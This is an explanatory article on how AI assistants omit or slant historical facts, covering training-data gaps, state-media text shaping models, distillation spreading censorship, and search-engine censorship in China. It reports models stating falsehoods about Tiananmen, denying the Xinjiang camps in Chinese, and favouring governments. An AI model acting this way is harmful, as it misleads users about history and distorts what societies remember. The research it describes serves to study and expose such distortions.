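# Selective silence in AI assistants and collective historical memory

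## What selective silence is, and why it matters for collective memory

Selective silence is a pattern in which a source withholds or reduces information on some topics while answering comparable questions on others, whether or not anyone intends the difference. The term can apply to school textbooks, search engines, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, which answer questions in ordinary language. Assistants have drawn attention because many people now use them to look things up, and because someone trying to learn what happened will find it hard to notice what an answer leaves out. If enough people received answers with the same omission, it could become a gap in what their society remembers of its past.

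Suppose someone asks an assistant what happened in Beijing on the night of 3 June 1989. (The replies described here are invented examples.) In a full answer, the assistant explains that students and workers had occupied Tiananmen Square for weeks to demand political reform, that the Chinese government sent in the army, that soldiers fired on unarmed civilians in the surrounding streets, and that estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to thousands.

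A *refusal* is a reply that declines to answer the question, such as a one-sentence apology with an offer to talk about something else. The term also covers an answer that starts to appear on screen but vanishes before the user can read it.

An *omission* is an answer that addresses the question but leaves out facts central to it. The assistant might describe the student protests of that spring, mention the inflation and corruption that fed them, and end by saying that the authorities restored order in early June. Each sentence would be defensible, but the answer would never mention the killings. Every answer leaves something out, so the definition depends on a judgement about which facts are central. The killings are central by any reasonable test, because an account of that night without them misleads. Other cases are harder, especially in contested history, meaning past events whose facts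 or meaning are disputed by states or groups with a stake in them.

With *thin coverage*, answers are short, vague or wrong because the system has little good material on the topic, rather than by design. One common reason is a lack of text in the reader's language. Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, cite an estimate that 20.42% of web content is in English and 0.12% in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, a ratio of about 170 to one. A vague reply in Khmer about a massacre in one Cambodian district may therefore reflect only a shortage of text. Thin coverage and deliberate omission can look the same to the reader, whereas a refusal at least shows that something is missing.

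### How an assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant is built around a language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next. *Whose story wins?* (Pelevina and Mervaala, 2026) explains that the model builds a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time rather than retrieving a ready-made answer from a database. At each step, the model ranks possible continuations by their probability, given the question and the text so far, and the system picks one of the likely ones. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Because the choice involves chance, the same question can produce different replies. A fact can also go missing without anyone deleting it, because the replies that would include it are all unlikely.

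The model learns the probabilities from its training data, a very large body of text. Developers then put the model through post-training, in which they reward some kinds of reply and discourage others. Post-training shapes the tone and format of replies, as well as which questions the model declines.

Most assistants surround the model with other software. With web search, a program turns the user's question into a query, fetches pages, and gives the model passages from them along with the question, so the reply draws on both the fetched text and the training data. Separate filters may check the question before the model receives it, or check the reply as it forms and block or replace it, which is how an answer can disappear halfway through.

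Any of these parts could have removed the killings from the answer about Beijing. The training data might rarely mention them in the language of the question. Post-training might have rewarded evasive replies, the search engine might have returned only official pages, or the date might have triggered a filter. The reasons for such choices also vary, and include law and caution. Chinese rules on AI services require providers to keep certain political content out of replies. Pelevina and Mervaala point out that safeguards developers add to reduce bias can themselves become a form of censorship.

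### Collective memory, and where silence enters it

The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs (1877–1945) founded the study of collective memory by arguing that people remember as members of groups such as families, churches, classes and nations. In his account, the group supplies the dates, places and familiar stories that make sense of a single recollection, and what its members recall changes with the group's concerns. Following Halbwachs, Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer (2025), in *ROBOPSY PL[AI]*, define collective memory as the memories that members of a group share and that matter to their common identity. Members need not have lived through the events, since texts, monuments and rituals can pass the memories on. Collective memory consists of what members commonly know and believe about their shared past, which may differ from what historians have established. For example, historians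 may have documented a massacre thoroughly even though most people under thirty in the country where it took place have never heard of it.

Halbwachs explains why a group's memory depends on what circulates within it. For an account of how things fail to circulate, the standard work is *Silencing the Past* (1995) by the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot. He argued that silence enters history at four moments:

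- the making of sources, when some events and people leave traces and others do not;
- the making of archives, when someone gathers and keeps part of those traces;
- the making of narratives, when someone retrieves facts from the archive and arranges them into a story;
- the judgement of significance, when a society decides in retrospect which stories matter.

Trouillot's main case was the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people overthrew French colonial rule and founded a state in 1804. Most of them could not write and left few documents, so the record of their war came largely from their enemies. Western historians who did have documents long treated the revolution as a minor episode beside the American and French ones. Trouillot also wrote about Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born officer who kept fighting the French after other commanders had joined them. His rival Henry Christophe,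 later king of Haiti, had him killed and then built a palace called Sans-Souci, which is what visitors remember. Trouillot offered the four moments as tools of analysis and stressed that they overlap in practice.

He wrote long before AI assistants existed, but extending his scheme to them is useful. An assistant doesn't witness events, so it plays little part in making sources. That could slowly change as machine-written text spreads across the web and later authors and models draw on it.

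The making of archives has a much closer counterpart, because developers assemble something like an archive when they choose which text to train on. A search engine's index is similar. But a historian can ask to see an archive's catalogue, whereas the exact content of the leading models' training data is not public, as Ulloa and colleagues note. Outsiders can only use the models' answers to infer what the data lacks.

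An assistant acts most directly in the making of narratives. Every answer to a historical question is a small narrative, selected from a mass of stored material and ordered to suit one reader. The assistant also has to judge what is significant, because a three-paragraph reply must give some matters a sentence and others none. Pelevina and Mervaala give an example from the Nordic countries, where the dominant national story presents a unified people who lead the world in equality. An alternative story gives weight to the colonial treatment of the Sámi, the Indigenous people of the far north. Even with no censor involved, an answer on the history of Nordic equality could follow the dominant story throughout, contain no error, and never mention the Sámi.

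Jahrmann and colleagues found a related difference in an art installation in Vienna, where visitors could play through the 1936 murder of the philosopher Moritz Schlick with a choice of five language models as narrator. In one game, ChatGPT's narration stressed the influence of right-wing ideology on the killer, Schlick's former student Johann Nelböck. The researchers gave the record of that game to Grok and asked it to check the accuracy. Grok described Nelböck's motives as "personal and psychological, not directly political". One game and one follow-up question prove little about either product, but a person who consulted only one of them would have learned only one explanation for the murder.

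This variability distinguishes assistants from older carriers of collective memory. Ulloa and colleagues contrast the mostly single narrative that newspapers and broadcasters send to everyone with the individually worded reply that a language model gives each user. When a textbook omits a massacre, every pupil in the country has the same page, and a critic can point to it. An assistant may omit the massacre in only some replies, so a critic needs many replies, not a single screenshot, to establish how often it does so. Two classmates may receive different versions without finding out. The variation may also protect memory to some degree, since a fact missing from one reply can appear in the next, unless a filter or refusal rule removes it every time.

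### How many people ask assistants about the past

By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). In the United States, 49% of adults now use chatbots, up from 33% two years before, according to Pew Research Center findings reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Many more people see AI-written answers without asking for them. In the US, 77% of adults come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, according to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026).

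How much of this use concerns history is far less clear. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together make up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, but "seeking information" is a broad category. For their own *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories. Seeking information accounted for 22.0% of these conversations, and they note that the category includes medical symptoms, celebrity trivia and legal questions. Coursework accounted for 19.6%, and science, technology and mathematics dominated it in all four countries. Questions about the past are somewhere within these shares, but the study gives no figure for them. The shares also do not describe whole countries, because the participants were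 digitally literate people who do paid work online, and they were younger than the general adult population in India and Pakistan and older in Brazil.

The closest thing to a figure for history comes from *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the donated conversation histories of 300 users in the United States and four European countries. One of its 40 topics is "Politics & History", which ranges from factual questions about the past to analysis of current events. The four largest topics were health (10.1%), finance (9.4%), roleplay (6.4%) and mental health (5.7%), so politics and history together made up at most 5.7% of conversations, and history alone less. In the same study, 60% of participants preferred AI tools to traditional search engines for finding information. This may not hold for newer or less active users, because the researchers admitted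 only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

Heavy use of chatbots in general does not guarantee heavy use for any one subject. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults used chatbots for that purpose, in a year when about half used them for something. Without a similar survey question about history, researchers tend to assume the answer. Jahrmann and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that people increasingly consult language models about historical events. This is plausible, since if only 1% of OpenAI's weekly users asked about the past, that would be 12 million people a week. But the 1% is a guess, and the estimate does not show who asks, about which events, or whether they also read anything else.

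### From a silent answer to a changed memory

The claim that assistants could alter collective memory depends on a chain of causes. Something in the training data, the search results or the refusal rules leads an assistant to leave a fact out of its answers. Readers then fail to learn the fact, or forget it, and this happens to so many of them that the common knowledge of a population shifts.

Researchers have studied some parts of this chain better than others. They can measure answers directly with an audit, which puts a fixed set of questions to a system and scores the replies. Jahrmann and colleagues examined what models produce but expressly left aside how using them changes users' memory. The evidence on readers comes mainly from experiments on "mnemonic silence", in which psychologists test what people forget when a speaker leaves out part of a story. The evidence on populations comes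 from older forms of censorship.

The share of assistants' answers that omit a fact is a poor guide to how many people don't know it. A rough estimate of the omission's effect multiplies three values: the share of a population that asks an assistant about an event, the share of those people whose answer omits the central fact, and the share of that remaining group who neither know the fact already nor learn it elsewhere. If these are 10%, 60% and 50%, most answers omit the fact, but the silence leaves only 3% of the population ignorant of it. In a country where most people rely on assistants, nearly all the assistants follow the same rule, and schools and newspapers also avoid the subject, the values might be 60%, 90% and 90%. The result would be almost 49%, although schools and newspapers would also be responsible for much of that ignorance.

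All of these numbers are invented, and the sum ignores indirect routes, such as a teacher who prepares a lesson with an assistant and passes its gaps on to a class that never used one. Real values for the last term are especially hard to find, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and no generation has yet gone through all of school with assistants.

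## How training data leave gaps in what a model knows of the past

Without web search, a language model can answer a question about the past only from what it learned in training. During training, a program gives the model a passage and has it predict each next token. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. In an invented example, a strike at a sugar mill ended when soldiers shot forty workers. Training on a single passage about the strike makes the model slightly more likely to mention the shooting after the mill's name. Several hundred passages in varied wording strengthen that link until the model can produce the fact however a user phrases the question. If only two passages mention the shooting, the link stays weak, and the adjustments for billions of other passages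 can erase it.

A user who asks about the mill will usually still get a fluent answer, even though the training data contain little about its strike. The model has learned from accounts of many other strikes how they tend to end, so it may say that the owners negotiated and the men went back to work, which fits most strikes but is wrong about this one.

### How often a fact has to appear

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy depends on the number of training documents that contain a fact. For each question in two large trivia collections, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They then put the questions to models whose training data they could search. The largest, BLOOM, answered about 25%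 of questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

The counts are approximate. When the researchers checked 300 of the matched documents by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. Of ten documents counted as relevant, only three or four may state the fact.

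A correlation like this could arise because obscure questions are harder for everyone, so Kandpal and colleagues compared the models with people. Human readers who had the background text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The team also trained two models of 4.8 billion parameters, one on a large web collection and the other on the same collection without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions with few, so the deletion made little difference there.

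A censor who deletes pages from a country's web removes potential training data, much as the researchers did. If the experiment is a guide, deletion most reduces a model's knowledge of events that people had written about widely, because the model would have known little about obscure ones anyway. The comparison is loose, since the researchers removed every matching document, whereas a government can usually remove only those within its reach, and often in only one language.

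Larger models recall more, but in the 2022 experiments they gained slowly on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, several thousand times as many as BLOOM, to do well on them. That estimate is based on the data and training methods of the time, so it is a poor guide to how much current models can recall. Their finding about data sources may be more durable. They compared five independently assembled text collections and found that the same facts were common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would mean an identical order). A company that adds a second web collection will therefore mostly add more text about facts its model can already recall. Rival assistants are also likely to have many of the same gaps, so a reader who checks one against another may not discover them.

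Researchers call such rarely mentioned facts the "long tail" of knowledge. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review research on how models lose or distort this knowledge, and argue that common ways of testing models hide the problem. For example, if 20 of a test's 1,000 questions concern rare facts, a model can miss all 20 and still score 98%.

### Which parts of history models know less well

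People have written far more about some regions' pasts than about others, so a model's recall should be uneven too. Hauser and colleagues published an early large test, HiST-LLM, in 2024. It draws on the Seshat Global History Databank, in which specialists record features of past societies, and *LLMs4All* (2025) puts its size at 600 societies and 36,000 data points. The best model of the time, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46% on four-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%. The more advanced models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa.

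Scarcity of text is a plausible reason for those low scores, but HiST-LLM does not isolate its effect. The models also did better on earlier periods than on later ones, although far more text exists about the later ones. The questions about early societies may have been easier, since a model will often be right if it answers "absent" whenever it is asked whether a Neolithic village had a particular institution.

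Later benchmarks also found weaknesses outside the English-speaking world. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from the Polish school-leaving exam, cites HiBenchLLM, a 2025 benchmark where models did worse on non-Anglophone material, including French. France has an extensive written history, so models can be at a disadvantage even in a major language. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on the Chinese imperial examinations, which shaped East Asian politics and society for over 1,300 years, and found that even the strongest struggled with complex questions. However, the questions require reasoning from evidence, so poor answers may not result from gaps in the training data.

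The size of the regional gap in current assistants is uncertain. Many now use reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) notes that researchers had not systematically tested such models on historical tasks. Reasoning may help a model eliminate implausible answers, but it can't supply the name of a village that the training data never mentioned.

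### What censorship removes and state media add

Governments can change the balance of text about an event by deleting some accounts and publishing others. Suppose that 1,000 web pages discuss a protest and 200 of them, or 20%, mention that soldiers killed protesters. If censors delete 180 of those 200 pages, the share that mention the killings falls to 2.4% (20 of 820). If state newspapers then publish 2,000 articles about the restoration of order that omit the killings, the share falls to 0.7%.

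The two operations probably harm a model's answers in different ways. Deletion reduces the number of documents that state the fact, and Kandpal and colleagues' evidence suggests that this makes the model less able to state it, even when a user asks directly. The added articles leave that number unchanged, but a model trained on them learns that accounts of the protest normally don't mention any deaths. It could then confirm the killings when asked directly and still omit them from a general summary.

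There is some direct evidence that training on a censored source produces a different model. In 2021 the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, on Baidu Baike, a Chinese-language encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, and on Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. Words such as "democracy" had more negative associations in the vectors from Baidu Baike. The experiment compared whole encyclopedias, so it couldn't separate the effect of what censors removed from the effect of what the remaining authors chose to write.

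Yang and Roberts later joined a larger team to study the text that states add to training data. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues point out that state outlets have an advantage as suppliers because they publish in large volumes and often without a paywall, while some independent newspapers charge readers or sue AI companies to keep their articles out. The team makes its case in six studies, five of them about China.

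### From state media to a model's answers

The first study searched for state-written text in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training models in many languages. The researchers compared its 189.5 million Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. They counted a document as a match when it shared enough five-word sequences with these articles to suggest copying. They found 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

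Among documents in the training data that name political leaders or institutions, the share with language that overlaps with official text ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. It was highest for documents about meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Pages about football and the weather were near the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked official domains would miss most of the overlapping text.

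Since the leading companies keep their training data private, the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised state phrasing. The researchers selected 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave the first ten words to several GPT and Claude models, and checked whether they could complete the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

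The team later repeated this test with ten newer models. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website, newer and larger models completed more phrases. But the team also explicitly told the newer models to continue the text without commentary, which may explain part of the increase.

Memorised phrases do not prove that a model's opinions have changed, and the third study tested that link by experiment. The researchers took Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese training data, and trained copies of it further on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

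- news that the government had scripted;
- other news from state-controlled media, on similar topics and dates;
- a random sample of the remaining Chinese documents in CulturaX.

They then asked each copy 144 questions about China and compared its answers with the original model's. If the extra training had no effect, the copy's answers should have been more favourable to the Chinese government about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, they were more favourable in almost 80% of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect.

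When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, with power concentrated in the central government. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country whose socialist system reflected "people's democracy". The copy trained on the random sample still answered that China was autocratic, which suggests that the content of the scripted news mattered and that Chinese-language text alone did not cause the reversal.

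The experiment probably overstates how much the same articles would affect a model in ordinary training. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that models respond more strongly to documents they were trained on recently. Llama 2 had also been trained on relatively little Chinese text before the experiment, so the scripted articles made up a larger share of its Chinese training text than they would in a model trained on many millions of Chinese documents.

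Since the effect was strongest in Chinese, the team expected commercial models to describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, so the model was not simply more positive in Chinese. When another language model judged the answers, the larger models showed a bigger difference, with 84.0% for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5. The fifth study found the same tendency with questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

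The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries. The team chose countries that are home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers, because a government's media can dominate the text in such a language. They asked roughly 134 questions per country in both the local language and English. The less free a country's media, the more the local-language answers favoured those in power. In countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages differed little, or the local-language answers were less favourable.

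Countries with tightly controlled media differ from others in many ways, including how much text their citizens put online, so the correlation alone cannot establish the cause. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies has other possible explanations, but argue that media control explains all six results better than the alternatives. *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the companion website, reports the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

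### Training data or post-training?

A rival explanation is that political slant arises later, in post-training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven small open models before and after that stage. They described incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names so that neither role nor order could explain a preference.

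Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed greatly in post-training and came to favour China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one would expect from their developer's home country. With so few models, that count could be chance (p = 0.125), but a test that also used the size of the shifts gave stronger evidence (p = 0.032).

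This weakens the idea that a model trained mainly on Chinese text will automatically favour China. It does not refute Waight and colleagues, who asked about leaders and institutions and focused on differences between languages. Bladon and Bent's own figures contain a hint of such differences. Before post-training, all seven models moved slightly towards China when the questions changed from English to Chinese, although the readings for one model were unreliable and another may already have had some post-training. Bladon and Bent also accept that models may have preferences before post-training that a forced choice between two countries does not reveal.

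The dispute matters for selective silence because it affects what a developer would have to repair. If the training data lacked documents about an event, the developer would need to find some, but a model that learned to avoid the event in post-training may still know about it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied open Chinese models that had been trained to avoid certain topics. Qwen3 models often stated falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered correctly, which they could hardly do if they had never learned the facts.

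### From slant to silence

Waight and colleagues measured favourable slant, which is different from silence. A slanted answer can report a massacre and then defend the government that ordered it, while an answer with a neutral tone can omit the massacre. A judge who picks the more favourable of two answers doesn't record whether that answer praised the government more or left out more of what it had done.

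The comparison between languages is also limited because it detects only differences. *Model Audit*, the companion site's page on Chinese and English answers, gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of only 0.59 on questions about China, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The score is this low because the model's English answers were already strongly favourable to the Chinese government. A fact that a model omits in both languages would likewise not affect the score.

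The replications also left out refusals, the most obvious silences. They excluded any question that a model refused in either language, which removed 33.6% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's questions in the comparison across countries and 2.5% of GPT-5.5's. In the original studies, the judge received refusals along with other answers. Excluding them makes the measure of slant cleaner, but a model that refused every awkward question and answered the rest evenly would appear to have no problem.

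The six studies support the limited inference that models may recall suppressed events less often. They show that large amounts of text from a controlled media system reach training collections and that such text can change what a model says. The same system promotes some stories and suppresses others, so the collections should contain fewer accounts of the suppressed events in that language. Kandpal and colleagues found that models recall facts less often when fewer documents mention them. Each step is plausible, but Waight and colleagues did not count how many documents in CulturaX mention a particular suppressed event. A more direct test would count those documents in several languages and then ask models about the event in each language.

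A model may also answer poorly in Chinese about a subject that is well covered in English. Waight and colleagues cite research showing that a model's factual answers agree more between two languages when the languages share more vocabulary, and Chinese and English share very little. In Mendès France's test, reported in *Europe, we have a problem* (2026), the French model Mistral Medium denied the existence of the Xinjiang camps in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese but never in French or English, though the test did not establish why.

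### How gaps pass from one model to another

Models increasingly learn from text that other models have written. In one common method, called distillation, a developer sends thousands of questions to an existing model, the teacher, and trains a new model, the student, to produce similar answers. This is cheaper than paying people to write the answers. The student learns whatever patterns the answers contain. If the teacher declines to discuss a massacre, the training data will include refusals for the student to imitate. If the teacher describes the massacre but leaves out the deaths, the training data will include an account without its central fact, and there will be no refusal to alert the developer to the omission.

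Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, reports research in which a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers could inherit part of the Chinese model's silence on sensitive topics. American companies often build on open Chinese models to save money, but Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that some financial firms hesitate to do so, partly for fear that inherited censorship will distort answers on subjects such as the Chinese property market.

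Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American chip company Nvidia, shows how hard it is to trace what a model inherits from other models through its training data. The German company Aleph Alpha put 967 questions on topics sensitive in China to a range of models, and found the Chinese Communist Party's line in 17% of Nemotron's answers. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that Aleph Alpha attributes this to the records Nvidia used for later training. DeepSeek and Qwen models had generated about 3,500 of those 9.3 million records, or roughly one in 2,700.

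The small overall share may be the wrong figure to consider, because most of the 9.3 million records could concern mathematics, programming and other subjects unrelated to Chinese politics. If only 5,000 records (an invented figure) touched on Chinese politics and most of the 3,500 were among them, the Chinese models would have supplied most of the relevant examples. But if the 3,500 were mainly mathematics problems, they would be a poor explanation for what the model writes about Taiwan.

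The causal claim remains Aleph Alpha's interpretation. As Jarvis AI points out, the company has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells AI to governments and firms that want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. The party line could also have come from the web text used in the model's initial training. Nvidia's paper *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) notes that another Nvidia model, Nemotron 3 Nano, was built from the same base model with different post-training. If both models repeated the party line equally often, the base model would be the more likely source. Testing the effect of the 3,500 records themselves would require repeating the training without them.

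Training models on other models' output can also erode knowledge that nobody wants to suppress. Suppose one in every 100,000 documents mentions the shooting at the sugar mill, and each model imitates its training data perfectly. If the first model writes 100,000 new documents, the chance that none mentions the shooting is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%. If a second model learns only from those documents and writes 100,000 of its own, the chance that the shooting has disappeared rises to about 53%, and after a third round it is about 63%. Once the shooting has disappeared, no later model in the chain can recover it. An event mentioned in one of every 1,000 documents would almost certainly remain after all three rounds. Real models may lose rare material faster, because developers often set them to avoid unlikely continuations.

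Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output for several generations. The output deteriorated, and unusual content disappeared before common content. The deterioration was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original text in each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models avoided collapse when generated text was added to the original data instead of replacing it. Developers normally keep their older text, so a complete collapse is unlikely in practice. But that text can still shrink as a share of the training data. If machine-written pages about famous events multiply while there are still only two pages about the sugar mill, the shooting becomes a smaller part of what each new model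 learns.

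## What search engines leave out, and what assistants inherit from them

An assistant that searches the web can fill some of the gaps in its training data. Two pages about the shooting at the sugar mill may be too few for a model to learn about it in training, but a web search can find the fact from just one. However, the search engine must have indexed that page and ranked it high enough for the assistant to read it. The assistant's answer can therefore also omit what the search engine leaves out.

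### How an omission in search reaches an answer

An assistant with web search can still answer from training data alone, because the model usually determines whether to search. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental-health questions, sent 380 requests to each of three models with web search. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched in 50.3% of cases and Google's gemini-3.5-flash in 88.2%. Perplexity's Sonar searched every time because it has no option to skip it. When gpt-5.4-mini did not search, it still wrote a substantial answer, without citations. The search rates may differ for questions about history.

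If the model does search, the search engine looks up the model's queries in an index it compiled earlier. Vilella and Ruffo (2025) explain in *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* that a basic index lists, for each word, the documents that contain it. Modern engines also compare meanings, so a query about "killings" can match a page about a "massacre". A page outside the index cannot appear in the results, even though anyone with its address can open it.

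The engine then ranks the matching pages, and the assistant takes text from a few near the top. Suppose 40 pages match a query about the sugar mill, and the two that mention the shooting rank 12th and 30th. An assistant that reads only the first five receives nothing about the deaths. It could run a second, more specific search, but nothing in those five pages would prompt it to.

Finally, the model may use some of the passages it receives much more than others. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each page cited in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, was to support the statements in the summary. Pages with a negative tone scored 13.8 percentage points below the average for their summary. The study found no significant effect of this kind in an OpenAI model with web search. Accounts of massacres tend to have a negative tone,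 so the effect in AI Overviews could matter for history, although the study did not test that.

The model can also draw on its training, so the risk is greatest for facts that are both rare in the training data and missing from the top search results. Both can happen because few pages mention the fact.

### Which sources assistants retrieve on history

Huang and colleagues come closest to showing what assistants retrieve on historical questions. They took 11,000 queries that people had typed into Google, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, including history. For each query, they collected Google's ordinary results, any AI Overview, and answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with and without web search. Google produced an AI Overview for 81% of the history queries, compared with 57.8% of all queries.

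Wikipedia was the most cited site in every system, and it appeared in Google's ordinary results for 93% of history queries. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested four assistants on claims that fact-checkers had examined, and it also found that most of the assistants cited Wikipedia among their top sources. If a Wikipedia article leaves something out, several competing assistants could therefore leave it out too.

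Apart from Wikipedia, the systems used considerably different sources. Only about a quarter of the 100 sites that GPT-4o-mini cited most were also among the top 100 in Google's ordinary results. GPT-4o-mini cited almost no social media or forums (0.1% of citations, compared with 13.4% of Google's results) and relied more on encyclopedias and news agencies. This probably improves accuracy for most historical questions, but a survivor's forum post may be the only online account of an event that newspapers never reported.

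The queries date from around 2018, are in English, and mostly ask for simple facts. The researchers also collected Google's pages from a single location in Illinois. This data is weak evidence of what an assistant retrieves when someone asks in Turkish about the Armenian genocide. A model tested on its own can also behave differently from the product people use. In *Sources of Truth*, ChatGPT cited 641 different sites in English, whereas gpt-5.4-mini, accessed through OpenAI's API, cited 21.

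### Baidu and Google in China

Research on what search engines omit long predates AI assistants, and much of it concerns China. In late 2010, the communication scholar Min Jiang searched from inside mainland China for 316 events that Chinese internet users had discussed widely. She collected the top ten results for each event from Google and from Baidu, China's leading search engine, for a total of 3,160 links per engine. Her article *The business and politics of search engines* reports that only 6.8% of the results overlapped. Baidu often linked to its own encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, but rarely to the Chinese Wikipedia, which appeared much more often in Google's results.

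Such a low overlap does not by itself show censorship, because engines index and rank pages differently everywhere and Baidu had a commercial reason to favour its own encyclopedia. Jiang's test of whether the links worked reveals more about political control. *Search Control in China*, an interview (Jiang and Dîngă, 2014), reports that 400 of Google's links and 171 of Baidu's did not open from China. The Great Firewall, which blocks foreign sites at China's borders, accounted for 299 of Google's failures but only 24 of Baidu's. Most of Baidu's failures were ordinary broken links.

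Jiang could test only the links that an engine displayed, so a page that Baidu left out of its results did not count as inaccessible. The test therefore does not show that Baidu's users were missing less. A Google user who clicked on a blocked link had at least seen its title and knew the page existed. Jiang gives the Arab Spring as an example of information being left out of the results. Search results about it in China came only from state-sanctioned sources, which focused on the rescue of Chinese citizens and rarely mentioned the protests.

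Google agreed to filter its Chinese service when it entered the market in 2006, but it put a notice at the foot of affected pages saying that some results did not appear because of local laws and policies. Users could tell that the list was incomplete, but not which pages were missing. Google announced in January 2010 that it would stop filtering, and then moved the service to Hong Kong. In 2012 it added a different notice, which warned mainland users when a search term was likely to break their connection, and removed it within the year. Proposals for assistants to disclose what they withhold follow the same idea.

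### Searches that return only approved sites

The most detailed study of search censorship in China is Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023). Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined eight platforms, including the web search engines Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft's Bing. It distinguished hard censorship, in which a search returns nothing, from soft censorship, in which it returns only pages from approved sources.

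An outsider who finds no results for a name usually cannot tell whether a censor intervened or no pages exist. The researchers solved this by using queries that should always return results. On Bing, for example, they searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the name they were testing. Because so many pages contain "microsoft", an empty result meant that the name had triggered a censorship rule. To detect soft censorship, they limited the same search to Microsoft's website, which Chinese censors were unlikely to have approved as a source of political news.

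Citizen Lab first tested the names of 18,863 well-known people. At least one platform censored 1,054 of them, or more than one in 18. On the web search engines, nearly all the censorship was soft. Baidu and Sogou each returned no results for only two names, and Bing did so for none. It then took 83 names that all three engines censored softly and checked which of 326 sites could appear in the results.

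| Search engine | Names censored | Sites allowed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Sogou | 282 | 13 to 67, depending on the name |
| Baidu | 219 | about 70 or 301, depending on the name |
| Bing, in mainland China | 189 | 92 |

Most of the approved sites were news outlets with state approval, and most of the rest belonged to the government or the Communist Party.

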